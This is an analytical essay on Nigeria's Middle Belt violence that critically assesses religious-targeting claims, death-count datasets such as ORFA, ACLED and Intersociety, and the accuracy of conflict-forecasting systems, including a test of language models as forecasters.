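Mediation can work when somebody funds it. An evaluation published by Weathering Risk, a climate and security initiative, found that mediated agreements between farmers and herders had helped reduce violence and restore access to markets, although the initiative was reporting on its own programme. Monitors are also expensive to train and supervise, so a system like CEWARN can cover some border districts in detail but can't easily supply a land variable for every grid cell in Africa.

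## Religious targeting and the Nigerian death counts

In Nigeria's Middle Belt, the two sides of a land dispute often also differ in religion, so it is hard to tell whether gunmen attack a village because it is Christian or because they want its land. Only the first is religious targeting, which means choosing victims or sites because of their religion.

### The case for religious targeting

The most careful case for religious targeting comes from two linked organisations that exist to promote religious freedom. The Observatory of Religious Freedom in Africa (ORFA) records killings and abductions in Nigeria along with the victims' religion, and the International Institute for Religious Freedom (IIRF) publishes research based on those records.

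In *Correcting the religious freedom narrative in Nigeria* (2026), Dennis Petri, the IIRF's director, rejects two popular accounts of the violence. One is that Nigerian Christians are suffering a genocide, a legal claim that he says the evidence doesn't support. The other is that the killings are a dispute over land and water made worse by climate change. Petri accepts that herders and farmers compete for land and water, but he argues that this competition can't explain which villages the attackers choose, which buildings they burn and which local leaders they kill. If only resources mattered, he would expect attacks to be spread more evenly across farming communities of every religion.

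Petri also points out that ACLED, the UN refugee agency and the main organisations that count displaced people don't record victims' religion. He thinks some never considered it important, some fear that asking would compromise their neutrality, and some can't collect it in a war zone. Analysts then find no sign of religion in the data and conclude that it doesn't matter. Petri is right that this conclusion doesn't follow, just as the lack of data on cattle routes doesn't show that land is unimportant.

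ORFA and IIRF's *Joint Submission to the UN Special Rapporteur* (2026) also includes evidence from *No Road Home*, a 2024 study of displaced Christians for which researchers interviewed 292 people in Borno and Plateau states. Christians in Borno said that militants demanded higher ransoms for them than for Muslims, and the highest for clergy. They also said that Boko Haram often left returning Muslims alone but threatened returning Christians with fines, forced conversion or death.

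Such accounts are better evidence of motive than a death count because they compare how the same armed group treated people of different faiths. However, local partners chose the interviewees and the study concentrated on Christians, so it can't show how Muslims would have described the same events. Petri cites the study for Benue and Plateau, but the interviews took place in Borno and Plateau, and the evidence of unequal treatment is stronger for Boko Haram than for the herders.

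Attacks on Christian farmers in central Nigeria peak in April and May, during the farming season. The land explanation predicts a peak when cattle can ruin the crops, which fits McGuirk and Nunn's results for the growing season. The timing therefore works against the submission, in which ORFA and IIRF argue that a conflict over resources can't explain it.

### The case for crime, land and insurgency

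Ladd Serwat, ACLED's senior Africa analyst, told Reuters in November 2025 that jihadist groups often present their campaigns as anti-Christian, but that in practice their violence is indiscriminate and devastates whole communities. He described it as one of several overlapping conflicts, which also involve political power, land, ethnicity and banditry.

The Nigerian Supreme Council for Islamic Affairs, the main Muslim umbrella body, also denies that there is a genocide against Christians. It blames the violence on poverty, bad government, crime and environmental pressure, and points out that the same violence kills Muslims. In August 2025, for instance, gunmen attacked worshippers during dawn prayers at a mosque in Unguwan Mantau, Katsina State. At least 50 people died there and in nearby villages. A state official said the attack was probably revenge for an ambush in which villagers had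 killed several gunmen.

An attack on a place of worship doesn't always have a religious motive. Gunmen who want to kill the men of a village can find many of them at the mosque at dawn. The same may be true of a church on a Sunday, and Petri himself describes rural churches in the Middle Belt as the centres of civic life. A kidnapper may likewise choose a priest because of his religious office, but with the aim of getting money from his congregation.

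ORFA's own figures also give this side some support. In Zamfara State, in the north-west, it identified 1,520 Muslims and 391 Christians among the civilians killed between October 2019 and September 2023. Many victims in the north-west are Hausa Muslims, and many of the gunmen are Fulani, who are also mostly Muslim. Raids of this kind can happen without a religious difference between attackers and victims, although such a difference could still make them more likely or more brutal in Plateau.

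Over six years ORFA counted almost equal numbers of abducted Christians (15,932) and Muslims (15,272), as one might expect if kidnappers take anyone whose relatives can pay. But ORFA argues that Christians are a minority in many of the states where kidnapping is most common, so their individual risk is about three times that of Muslims.

*Fear of the Unknown* (2021), by the aid organisation Mercy Corps, takes a position between the two. It examines religion and conflict in northern Nigeria and emphasises insecurity and mistrust more than religious belief. People who don't expect the state to protect them turn to their own group for safety, and they may come to see everyone in the other group as a threat. If Muslim herders raid a Christian village in a dispute over a trampled field, the villagers may take revenge on Muslims who had nothing to do with it, and those Muslims' relatives may then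 choose victims because they are Christian. On this account, religion can be important to how violence spreads even if it didn't start it.

Petri and Bainbridge, in *Violence in Nigeria* (2024), accept that such conflicts nearly always have several causes, and argue that an ethnic or economic cause doesn't rule out a religious one. That is true, but it doesn't establish that there is a religious cause. They also say it is reasonable to treat most of the violence as related to religious freedom, because fear and displacement disrupt Christian life. But these are effects of the violence, and a flood could also empty a church, so they don't show that anyone targeted Christians for their religion.

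Nigerians close to the violence also disagree. Jones and Kotarska (2025) studied local perceptions in the north for *Nigeria's Instability* and found that views of the threats often differ between places and groups, so interviews in one community are unlikely to settle the question.

### Who the 42,033 civilians were

ORFA combines ACLED's records with reports from a network of local partners, which supplied about 39% of the attacks in its 2025 data. ORFA's researchers compare the sources to avoid counting an attack twice, and ask the main partner to find out the victims' religion. ORFA understandably doesn't name that partner, for security reasons, so outsiders can't judge whether the network has better contacts in churches than in mosques.

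Between October 2019 and September 2025, ORFA recorded 79,323 deaths, of which 42,033 were civilians. It identified 22,835 of the civilians as Christian, 10,519 as Muslim and 184 as followers of African traditional religions. It could not establish the religion of the other 8,495.

ORFA also gives a second, larger set of totals: 28,551 Christians, 13,224 Muslims and 258 traditional worshippers. It divided the victims whose religion was unknown roughly in proportion to those whose religion was known, which added 5,716 to the Christian total and 2,705 to the Muslim total. Angelus News correctly described the larger totals as estimates, but Christian Today's *Nearly 30,000 Christians killed in Nigeria in six years* presented them as recorded deaths.

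The second set provides no new evidence about the ratio of Christian to Muslim deaths. It is 2.2 to 1 before and after, because the method assumes that the unknown victims had about the same mix of religions as the known ones. Without that assumption, the possible range is wide:

all unknown victims Muslim: 22,835 / (10,519 + 8,495) = 1.2

all unknown victims Christian: (22,835 + 8,495) / 10,519 = 3.0

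Neither extreme is likely. But even at the lower one, more Christians than Muslims would have died, if ORFA identified the other victims correctly and didn't miss many more Muslim deaths than Christian ones.

The victims whose religion is unknown are concentrated in the first two years. ORFA didn't add ACLED's records for those years until 2023, when it was too late to find out the religion of many victims. The last row of the table is ORFA's six-year totals minus its four-year totals, so it is accurate only if ORFA did not revise its figures for the earlier years.

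| Twelve months to September | Civilians killed | Religion unknown | Christians per Muslim among those identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7,434 | 38% | 3.6 |
| 2021 | 9,940 | 44% | 3.5 |
| 2022 | 7,651 | 6% | 2.2 |
| 2023 | 5,855 | 2% | 2.3 |
| 2024 and 2025 together | 11,153 | 7% | 1.4 |

ORFA interpreted the fall in the ratio up to 2023 as a sign that armed groups were increasingly attacking Muslims. That may be right, but the largest drop came in the year when ORFA began identifying the religion of nearly every victim, so the early records may have missed more Muslims. If the first two years had the same mix as the next four, the six-year ratio would be about 1.8.

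ORFA also counted oddly few traditional worshippers among the victims. It assumes that Plateau State is 60% Christian and 17% Muslim, which leaves 23% for everyone else. Yet in all of central Nigeria, including Plateau, it identified only 22 traditional worshippers among about 7,200 victims of known religion in the first four years. Attackers may rarely kill traditional worshippers, but more likely ORFA's sources count many of them as Christian or Muslim, or the population shares are wrong. Either mistake would affect any comparison of death rates.

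Other published totals come from the same data. The Guardian Nigeria's *Over 55,910 civilians killed in Nigeria in four years, says report* took its figure from ORFA's four-year study, but that total includes soldiers and members of armed groups, and the study counted 30,880 civilians. Barnabas Aid's *Nineteen Thousand Nigerian Christians Killed by Islamists in Just Six Years* (2026) gives 18,915 Christians killed by "Islamists", a figure that depends on which attackers get that label.

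### From 2.2 to "4.4 times"

ORFA's best-known claim is that Christians were killed at 4.4 times the rate of Muslims, after adjusting for population. Its four-year study gives the figures state by state and shows how it makes this kind of adjustment.

Take Kaduna State, where ORFA recorded 3,548 Christian and 621 Muslim deaths in four years, a ratio of 5.7. By its estimate, 35% of the people there are Christian and 50% are Muslim. Multiplying 5.7 by 50/35 gives 8.2, so a Christian in Kaduna was about eight times as likely to be killed as a Muslim. The following formula reproduces ORFA's national figure:

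adjusted ratio = Σ(C × m/c) / ΣM

C and M are the Christian and Muslim deaths in each state, and c and m are the two groups' shares of its population. The numerator is the number of Muslims who would have died if Muslims in each state had died at the Christian rate, and the denominator is the number who did die. For the first four years, the adjusted ratio is 6.5, compared with 2.7 unadjusted. Adding two more years of data lowers the adjusted ratio to 4.4.

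The formula gives some deaths far more weight than others. ORFA takes Zamfara to be 94% Muslim and 5% Christian, so each Christian death there counts as 18.8. It takes Benue to be 10% Muslim and 75% Christian, so each Christian death there counts as 0.13. One Christian killed in Zamfara affects the result as much as 141 killed in Benue. Benue and Plateau, the states at the centre of the argument about religion and land, had a quarter of the Christian deaths but contribute about 2% of the top line, while Zamfara, Sokoto and Katsina had 6% of the deaths and contribute 40%.

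So the national ratio depends heavily on how many Christians live in three mostly Muslim states. Nobody has a precise figure, because Nigeria's census has not asked about religion since 1963. If Christians made up 10% of the population in Zamfara and Sokoto and 14% in Katsina, twice the shares ORFA assumes, the ratio would fall from 6.5 to 5.1. Wrongly recording 100 dead Muslims in Zamfara as Christians would raise the ratio by about 0.4.

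The ratio is still 5.7 if we instead calculate how many Christians would have died at the Muslim rate in each state, which gives Benue far more weight and Zamfara far less. The weighting therefore doesn't explain the whole difference. According to ORFA's data and population estimates, Christians faced a much higher risk than Muslims in the same state.

A national comparison gives a smaller number. If Nigeria is half Christian and half Muslim, the six-year ratio of death rates equals the ratio of deaths, 2.2. If it is 55% Muslim and 45% Christian, the ratio is 2.7. These ratios measure something different, since they compare all Nigerian Christians with all Nigerian Muslims, including millions who live far from any fighting.

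Even a state may be too large a unit. About 73% of the Christian deaths in Kaduna occurred in four districts in or near the state's largely Christian south: Zangon Kataf, Kajuru, Chikun and Kaura. Suppose a state has two districts of equal population, one 90% Christian and the other 90% Muslim. Gunmen kill 200 people in the first and 50 in the second, ignoring religion when they choose victims within each district. The dead will include about 185 Christians and 65 Muslims. Since the state's population is evenly divided, the adjusted ratio of Christian to Muslim deaths is 2.8. Christians in the state are in more danger, but the ratio doesn't show why the gunmen killed more people in the first district. They may have wanted to kill Christians, or the district may have had better pasture or fewer police.

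Petri and Bainbridge also warn against reporting adjusted ratios as ratios of victims. In Kaduna, about four times as many Christians as Muslims were abducted, and after the adjustment a Christian was almost six times as likely as a Muslim to be abducted. It would be wrong to say that almost six times as many Christians were abducted. It would also be wrong to say that 4.4 times as many Christians were killed nationally, because that figure is adjusted too.

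### ACLED's count of religious attacks

The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that ACLED had recorded 11,862 attacks on civilians in Nigeria since January 2020, with 20,409 deaths. Sources reported the victims' Christian identity as a factor in 385 of the attacks, which killed 317 people, or 1.6% of all the deaths. Another 196 attacks targeted Muslims and killed 417 people.

ORFA's count of Christian dead over nearly the same period is about 70 times as large as ACLED's 317. This is partly because ORFA has additional local reports and records about twice as many civilian deaths overall. But the figures differ mainly because ORFA counts victims who were Christian, while ACLED's figure covers only attacks in which a source gave the victims' religion as a factor.

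Both counts can be correct. If gunmen kill 30 Christian farmers without stating a motive, ORFA adds 30 Christians to its total. ACLED also records the 30 deaths, but counts the attack as religious only if a source reports that religion played a part. If kidnappers seize a priest and later release him, ACLED may record an attack on a Christian with no deaths. Cases like this would help explain why the 385 attacks on Christians it recorded killed fewer than 385 people.

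ACLED's 1.6% is not an estimate of how much of the killing is religious, because attackers seldom announce their reasons and a reporter who hears of a raid by phone may not learn them. ORFA's total also does not estimate how many Christians died for their faith. The true number is probably somewhere between the two, but neither dataset can show where.

ORFA's figures for each type of attacker show that a ratio of victims reveals little about motive. The figures cover civilians of known religion killed between October 2019 and September 2023.

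| Attackers, as ORFA classed them | Christians killed | Muslims killed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Fulani herdsmen | 9,153 | 1,473 | 6.2 |
| "Cultists" (criminal gangs, many of which began as student fraternities) | 306 | 53 | 5.8 |
| Boko Haram | 971 | 548 | 1.8 |
| Other terrorist groups, including many bandits | 4,895 | 3,334 | 1.5 |
| Islamic State West Africa Province | 297 | 222 | 1.3 |

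The two jihadist groups are the most openly committed to a religious war, yet their ratios are among the lowest because they operate mainly in the mostly Muslim north-east. Cult gangs fight over territory and money, but most of their identified victims are Christian because the gangs are most active in the mostly Christian south. The herdsmen's high ratio also partly reflects where they attack, and their reasons for attacking there are disputed.

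Petri and Bainbridge see the herdsmen as the main source of the gap between Christian and Muslim deaths. They concede that researchers still need to find out whether wealth and old ethnic disputes coincide with religion in the places the herdsmen attack. Researchers would have to rule out those explanations before the ratio of Christian to Muslim deaths could count as evidence of religious targeting.

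### Intersociety's totals

The largest death counts come from Intersociety, a small Nigerian civil liberties group led by Emeka Umeagbalasi. In August 2025 it said jihadists had killed more than 100,000 Christians since 2009, including more than 7,000 in roughly the first seven months of 2025. Politicians including Donald Trump have spread its claims.

Intersociety adds its own new counts to totals from its earlier reports and from other organisations. It also counts Fulani herders as jihadists. When the BBC examined the figures in November 2025, Intersociety did not provide an itemised list of deaths that others could use to check the long-run total. For 2025, it had cited 70 media reports. The BBC found that these reports covered around 3,000 deaths in total, that about half didn't mention the victims' religion, and that some attacks seemed to appear more than once. Intersociety said the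 rest of its total included people it believed had died in captivity and eyewitness accounts that it couldn't publish.

In a January 2026 New York Times article, Umeagbalasi said he often infers victims' religion from where an attack took place. In religiously mixed areas, this can lead him to count Muslim victims as Christian. It also makes the claim that attackers single out Christians circular, because the claim rests partly on the assumption that their victims were Christian. Intersociety has stood by its figures.

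ORFA's records are a useful check on Intersociety's totals, because ORFA also believes that religious targeting is widespread. Its totals imply that about 6,100 identified Christians died in the two years to September 2025. Adding every victim of unknown religion would bring this to about 6,800, still fewer than Intersociety counted in about seven months. Petri calls Intersociety's totals untraceable and says they should be dropped. He worries that when journalists discredit them, readers also dismiss better evidence.

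ORFA's records are easier to check than Intersociety's, but not fully open. Petri describes them as publicly available, while the submission to the UN offers the underlying database only under confidentiality safeguards. Some secrecy is reasonable when villagers could be killed for talking, but ORFA could still let independent researchers re-examine a random sample of attacks.

### Comparing similar villages

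A better test would compare villages that are alike in everything that might attract an attack except religion. Researchers would pair mostly Christian farming villages with mostly Muslim ones that have similar land, crops, wealth and ethnic make-up, and are similar distances from cattle routes, forests and army posts. They would have to choose the pairs without knowing which villages had been attacked, so that peaceful villages had the same chance of being included.

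Suppose there are 200 pairs of villages. Over three years, armed groups attack neither village in most pairs and both villages in some, and these pairs provide little evidence about whether religion matters. In the other 40 pairs, they attack only one village. If religion makes no difference, the Christian village should be the one attacked in about 20 of these 40. If it is attacked in 30, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 450 tries.

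The pairs would be hard to find because religion and ethnicity overlap closely in much of the Middle Belt. Shiroro, a district of Niger State, might be a good place to start. ORFA recorded 571 Christian and 291 Muslim deaths there in four years, and the Gbagyi, one of the area's main farming peoples, include both Christians and Muslims. Comparing two Gbagyi villages would largely remove the ethnic difference that makes attacks by Fulani herders on Christian farmers in Plateau hard to interpret.

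If the Christian villages suffered more attacks, gunmen might still be choosing them because the police protect them less, or because a Muslim village has relatives or patrons among the herders. For further evidence, researchers could check whether the attackers burned the church in a mixed village but left the mosque standing, or asked captives about their faith before deciding whom to release. If the paired villages suffered equally, Petri's claim that land can't explain the choice of villages would be much harder to defend.

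## How accurate the systems have been

Most wars last for years, so anyone can forecast conflict fairly well by assuming that next year will look like this one. A warning system has to be more accurate than that assumption to be worth its cost, but published accuracy records often omit the comparison.

### The Early Warning Project's list of 30

The Early Warning Project treats the top 30 countries in its ranking as high-risk. In its tests on past data, about two in three new mass killings began in a country on that list. A list of 30 countries picked at random from the 168 would include about 18% of the countries where mass killings began, so the ranking does almost four times as well as chance.

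Even so, nearly every country on the list has no new mass killing in a given year. If two begin each year, an average of 1.3 occur in listed countries, leaving 28 or 29 of the 30 with none. A listed country has about a 4.4% chance of a new mass killing in a given year, and an unlisted country about 0.5%. That ninefold difference helps in deciding which countries to study, but a new mass killing is still unlikely in any one of them.

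A random list is also a weak baseline. A stronger one would be a list of the 30 countries where armed groups killed the most civilians in the previous year. The project's definition allows a new mass killing to begin in a country that already has one, so this list might also do well.

Mass killings are so rare that it would take a long time to find out which list was better. There might be 20 new ones in ten years. If the project's list included 13 of them, its long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. It would be practically impossible to tell whether a rival list that included 11 or 15 was better or worse.

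### VIEWS and last year's deadliest countries

PRIO reports that VIEWS correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024. Picking ten countries at random would identify about 0.5 on average. Picking the previous year's ten deadliest countries would do much better, but PRIO doesn't report how many of those stayed on the list.

Repeating the list of the ten deadliest places in 2022 would have correctly predicted at most eight of the ten for 2023, because the wars that began in Sudan in April and in Gaza in October added two places that had ranked far from the top the year before. VIEWS correctly predicted six. The 2022 list would have matched that if two more countries had dropped out of the top ten, and beaten it if fewer had. Without knowing how well the previous year's list would have done, six or seven correct out of ten is weak evidence of skill.

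The forecasts for 2026 allow a clearer test because they are far below the number of deaths UCDP had already recorded in 2025 when PRIO published the forecasts.

| | Recorded in 2025, part of the year | VIEWS forecast for 2026 | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 59,600 | 28,300 | 44,000 |
| Palestine/Israel | 14,000 | 7,700 | 10,900 |
| Sudan | 7,200 | 4,300 | 5,800 |

If a country's 2026 total exceeds the halfway figure, "the same as last year" will have been the better forecast. The true halfway figures will be somewhat higher than these, because the recorded deaths cover only part of 2025. Nobody can score the forecasts properly yet, because 2026 isn't over and UCDP revises its monthly counts before publishing final ones.

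PRIO says that VIEWS tends to err on the conservative side and that its forecasts account for the possibility of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza ending in 2026. Averaging over possible outcomes can make a sensible forecast look bad. If a war that killed about 60,000 people last year is equally likely to kill 60,000 again or to stop at once, the average is 30,000, which is wrong either way, while repeating last year's figure would be almost exactly right half the time.

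A ranking also depends on which deaths it counts. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* reports 10,029 conflict deaths in Mexico between August 2024 and July 2025, the sixth-highest total in the world. Mexico's absence from the ten countries VIEWS lists for 2026 is not necessarily an error, because VIEWS forecasts only fighting that involves a government, and most of the killing in Mexico is between criminal groups.

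Accuracy also falls as systems forecast further ahead. VIEWS publishes forecasts for up to 36 months ahead, but *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares a competing model with the live VIEWS forecasts for 2022 and 2023 only up to six months ahead. It argues that the rise and fall of violence probably can't be predicted reliably 12 months ahead.

### Two forecasting competitions

The VIEWS team has twice invited other researchers to compete on the same task, which makes it easier to compare methods fairly. In the first competition, teams had to forecast how much the number of deaths would change between October 2020 and March 2021. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) wrote in *The Results of a Prediction Competition* that models could predict changes better than a baseline, and that a combination of all the entries did significantly better than the average entry.

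Two years later the organisers were less positive. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) wrote that most of the models had done worse on common measures than one that predicted no change anywhere. Both accounts can be true, since a few good entries can do better than the no-change model even if most do worse. But if most entries do worse than predicting no change, beating the average entry is not much of an achievement.

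Thirteen teams entered 24 models in the second competition. The teams received data up to April 2024 and had to forecast deaths in state-based conflict for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. For each place and month, a team could submit up to 1,000 possible death tolls rather than a single number, so that a forecast could include a small chance of a very high death toll.

The organisers added a very simple benchmark called Conflictology. It takes a country's death tolls from the past 12 months and treats each as equally likely in every future month. If a country had no deaths in nine of those months and 10, 30 and 80 in the others, Conflictology gives a 75% chance of no deaths and a one-in-twelve chance of each of the other tolls. For a grid cell, it also uses the tolls from the eight neighbouring cells, for a total of 108 values. Weather forecasters have long used records of past weather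 as a benchmark in the same way. Two competitors, Drauz and Becker, had entered a model based on this idea before the organisers adopted it.

In February 2025, more than halfway through the forecast period, PRIO reported that Conflictology led the rankings for both countries and grid cells. The method needs only a list of last year's deaths and can be carried out by hand, but it ranked above teams that used neural networks, news archives and about 100 input variables.

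One of the closest rivals at country level was nearly as simple. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), by David Randahl and Johan Vegelius, describes a model that sorts countries by recent deaths into categories such as peace, low-intensity conflict and war, and estimates how often countries move between them. If 2% of countries at peace enter low-intensity conflict each month, the model gives a country at peace a 2% chance of doing so in each month of the forecast. It then draws a death toll typical of the category the country reaches. Unlike Conflictology, this model always leaves some chance of a new war.

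The challenge ended in 2025. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026) report in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* that their models finished first among all contributions for grid cells, according to the VIEWS team's evaluation. The models had been runners-up to Conflictology in February. Conflictology was a benchmark rather than a contribution, so their first place doesn't show whether they overtook it.

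### How much better than a forecast of peace

The main score in the challenge was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which compares a whole range of forecast outcomes with what happened:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x)]² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer. H(x) is 0 when x is below the recorded number of deaths and 1 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

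Lower scores are better. A forecast that gives an 80% chance of no deaths and a 20% chance of 50 deaths scores 2 (0.2² × 50) if nobody dies and 32 (0.8² × 50) if 50 people die. A forecast that gives a 100% chance of no deaths scores 0 in the first case and 50 in the second. If the 20% risk is correct, the first forecast averages 8 over many months and the second averages 10, so reporting the risk honestly improves the score only slightly.

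Mittermaier and colleagues also tested their models on each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data from before that year. The table compares the average CRPS of their main model with those of three simple alternatives across Africa and the Middle East.

| Year | Main model | Past 12 months, cell and neighbours | Same as the last known month | No deaths anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.147 | 0.386 | 0.144 |
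| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.115 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.165 | 0.132 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.970 | 0.940 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.131 | 1.457 | 1.138 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.250 | 9.750 | 0.224 |

The model beat all three forecasts it was compared with every year. But every year, a forecast of peace everywhere, which is useless to an aid agency, also beat one that repeated the deaths from the last known month. The repeated-month forecast did worst in 2023, when it used deaths from October 2022. Ethiopia's war in Tigray was then at its height and ended in a truce days later, so the forecast was very inaccurate. A developer who reports beating last month's figures may therefore not have achieved much.

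Compared with the forecast of universal peace, the model reduced the error by 10–12% from 2018 to 2020 and by 4% in 2023. It predicted hardly any of the killing in the Tigray war, the deadliest African war of the period, and in 2021 and 2022, when that war dominated the death toll, it reduced the error by only 1–2%.

Mittermaier and colleagues ran a simulation to test whether such small differences were meaningful. They created artificial death tolls with about as many zeros as the real data, started with nearly perfect forecasts, then replaced a growing share of the forecasts for violent cells with forecasts of no deaths. Each additional 10% replaced raised the CRPS by 0.018 in a year like 2018 and by 0.027 in a year like 2023. Their best models had beaten the best simple rival by 0.007 on average, which in the simulation corresponds to getting roughly 3–4% more of the violent cells right,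 or more if the forecasts also contain random errors. They conclude that the improvement is real, and it probably is, but it is modest.

In a country-by-country comparison with five benchmarks, the main model ranked first in countries that had some violence that year. Across all countries it ranked fifth on average, because it never rules out violence completely and so scores slightly worse in every peaceful country.

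In one Cameroonian cell near the Nigerian border, the model gave less than a 1% chance of any deaths in months when many people died. Elsewhere it predicted a raised risk for a whole cluster of cells near an active conflict, but only some of them had deaths. Like other systems, it was better at predicting where people would die than when. Its forecast for a violent cell changed little from month to month, while deaths came in sudden bursts.

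### Places without recent violence

Conflictology, the method that led the rankings in February 2025, gives a 100% chance of peace to any country that has had 12 quiet months. It therefore cannot warn of a new war, which is the warning a government would most want. It could still lead because new wars are rare. In the six test years, only about 1 in 100 cell-months had any deaths, and most of those were in places with recent fighting. A model could get much better at predicting outbreaks without noticeably improving its average score.

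Mueller and Rauh set out to solve the "hard problem" of predicting when conflict will break out in a quiet country. Conflict history looks the same for a quiet country that is about to collapse and for one that will stay peaceful for decades, and slow-moving figures such as income don't show which year conflict will start.

News reports can change within weeks. Mueller and Rauh's system uses a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same articles. One group, or topic, might include "court", "judge" and "trial", and another "troops", "border" and "shelling". The program then estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic. If coverage of a country moves from trade towards arrests and protests, its monthly topic shares change even if no one has died yet. Mueller and Rauh found that such shifts helped to predict violence even in countries with no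 earlier conflict.

Their ConflictForecast team also entered the VIEWS challenge, but PRIO did not name its model among the leaders in February 2025. The result is a poor test of what news adds to a forecast, though, because the score depended mostly on places where fighting was already under way.

A bigger limitation for Nigeria is that newspapers mostly cover national events. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025) notes that this makes news text hard to use for local forecasts. Newspapers may not report a blocked cattle route in Benue until somebody is killed, though they will publish thousands of articles about a disputed election in Abuja.

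*The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* found that detailed local data were not enough to predict new outbreaks of violence in Colombia and Indonesia. The best models in the study used detailed histories of different types of violence. A district's record of riots, land clashes and rebel attacks was more useful than its total level of violence. Systems trained only on battle deaths may therefore leave out some of the most useful information.

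Von der Maase's own model makes fuller use of conflict history. It treats each month of violence in Africa and the Middle East as an image in which each pixel is a grid cell and its brightness is the number of deaths. A neural network processes these images in order and predicts the next 36 months. After training on data up to 2015, it forecast 2016–2018 better than the 2020 version of VIEWS, which used far more kinds of data. It also covers fighting between non-state groups and attacks on civilians, so it matches the kinds of violence in the Middle Belt more closely than the current VIEWS model does. But it too uses only past violence as input, so in places with none it has little to base a forecast on except violence nearby.

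### Language models as forecasters

Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about politics and war, so they might detect dangers that a table of past deaths leaves out. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and the open-source LLaMA-2 on conflicts in the Horn of Africa and the Middle East between 2020 and 2024. The models estimated the number of deaths in a month and predicted whether a country would see escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace. In one version they used only what they had learned in training, and in the other they also received a summary of the past three months' news, measures of its tone, and weekly death counts.

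The best result was for Somalia, where GPT-4's death estimates, converted into the four labels, were right for 83% of months. The model was given no recent news. Nemkova and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned useful general patterns.

GPT-4's 83% accuracy in Somalia reflects how little the country's label changed over the period. In a country where three labels occur, a forecaster who gives the same label every month gets every month with that label right and all the others wrong. The recall for the three labels is then 100%, 0% and 0%, an average of exactly one third. GPT-4's average recall in Somalia was 0.3333, and its other published scores there also match those of a forecaster who never changes the answer. The same is true of its scores in Ethiopia, Sudan, Israel and Iran.

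Adding news had mixed effects. GPT-4's average error for monthly deaths fell from 176 to 97 in Iran, rose from 326 to 363 in Somalia, and barely changed in Sudan. Its error for Israel fell from 218 to 94, but this improvement is doubtful. LLaMA-2 without news has the same error of 94, to two decimal places, and several other scores also match, so somebody may have copied a column by mistake. For Ethiopia, every GPT-4 score is identical with and without news.

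The test was also easier than real forecasting. Both models learned from text written during part of the test period, which may have included reports of some of the events they were asked to predict. They are also several generations behind the models available in late 2026, so their poor results are weak evidence of what current ones could do. A convincing test would publish a current model's forecasts in advance and compare their accuracy with Conflictology's, with separate results for places with no recent violence.

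### What accuracy says about causes

The models are good at identifying violent places but poor at predicting when violence will occur, which limits what anyone can learn from them about its causes. In parts of the Middle Belt, Christian and Muslim communities live close together, farms border on pasture, and the police are weak. All three conditions are present in both quiet and violent months. A model could correctly mark such a district as dangerous because of any of them, or because people have been killed there before.

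In the study of Colombia and Indonesia, socio-economic data could largely replace the records of past violence as inputs. If two quite different sets of inputs predict about equally well, a researcher can't tell from their accuracy which one contains the causes.

Conflict history is especially ambiguous about causes. Von der Maase suggests that past deaths predict so well partly because they are a proxy for things nobody measures locally from month to month, such as a breakdown of local authority, a sudden rise in religious tension, or a loss of access to resources. These are close to the rival explanations for the killings in Nigeria, so a forecast from past deaths could be accurate whichever explanation is right. Mittermaier and colleagues make the same point about unobserved factors and add that some of the apparent randomness in conflict may be due to missing data, for example on what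 the main actors want.

Predictive accuracy can still be evidence against some causal claims. If drought usually turns peaceful districts violent, a model with good drought data should predict outbreaks in those districts better than a model without it. If it doesn't, the claim is too strong or the data are too poor to test it. Better predictions would show that drought data add information the other inputs lack, although drought could still be a proxy for another cause. A weaker claim, that drought makes some killings more likely where cattle routes are blocked, could be true even if drought data barely improved the model's accuracy.

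A forecast also looks less accurate when it helps prevent violence. If a warning leads officials to settle a dispute and nobody dies, the warning counts as a false alarm. An agency that judged its forecasters only by accuracy would penalise them for the warnings that did the most good. Telling these cases from ordinary false alarms requires estimating what would have happened without the intervention, which takes a causal argument.

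Some users now want explanations as well as forecasts. According to PRIO, Canada's defence department and armed forces launched a challenge in 2024, with VIEWS as a technical partner, in which teams forecast conflict deaths and submit machine-generated explanations of their models' outputs. The organisers can compare the forecasts with recorded deaths but have no similar record of why those people died, so a team could win on accuracy with a wrong explanation.

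## Whether a model's output can reveal causes

Software can divide any forecast into contributions from its inputs. Whether those contributions reveal anything about causes depends on what the model leaves out and how its inputs are related to each other.

### A cause missing from the model

Suppose researchers use a linear model, which is a weighted sum of its inputs, to estimate how much D affects Y, but their data don't include Z, which also affects Y. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, derives the standard formula for the estimate they will get:

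estimated effect = τ + γ × θ

τ is the true effect of D, assuming that Z is the only cause they have missed. γ is the effect of Z on Y among cases with the same D and the same values of the other inputs. θ is the association between the missing cause and D, or how much higher Z tends to be when D is one unit higher. The error, γ × θ, is the omitted-variable bias. It is zero if Z has no effect on the outcome or no association with D. Collecting more cases of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

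Consider an invented country where half the districts are religiously mixed. Contested grazing routes exist in 80% of the mixed districts and 20% of the others. Attacks occur in 10% of districts with such a route and 2% of districts without one, whatever their religion. The attack rates are then

mixed districts: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

other districts: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

An analyst who has data on religion but not on routes will estimate that religious mixing adds 4.8 percentage points to the risk. In the formula, τ is 0, γ is 8 points and θ is 0.6 (80% minus 20%), so the bias is 4.8 points, which is the whole estimate.

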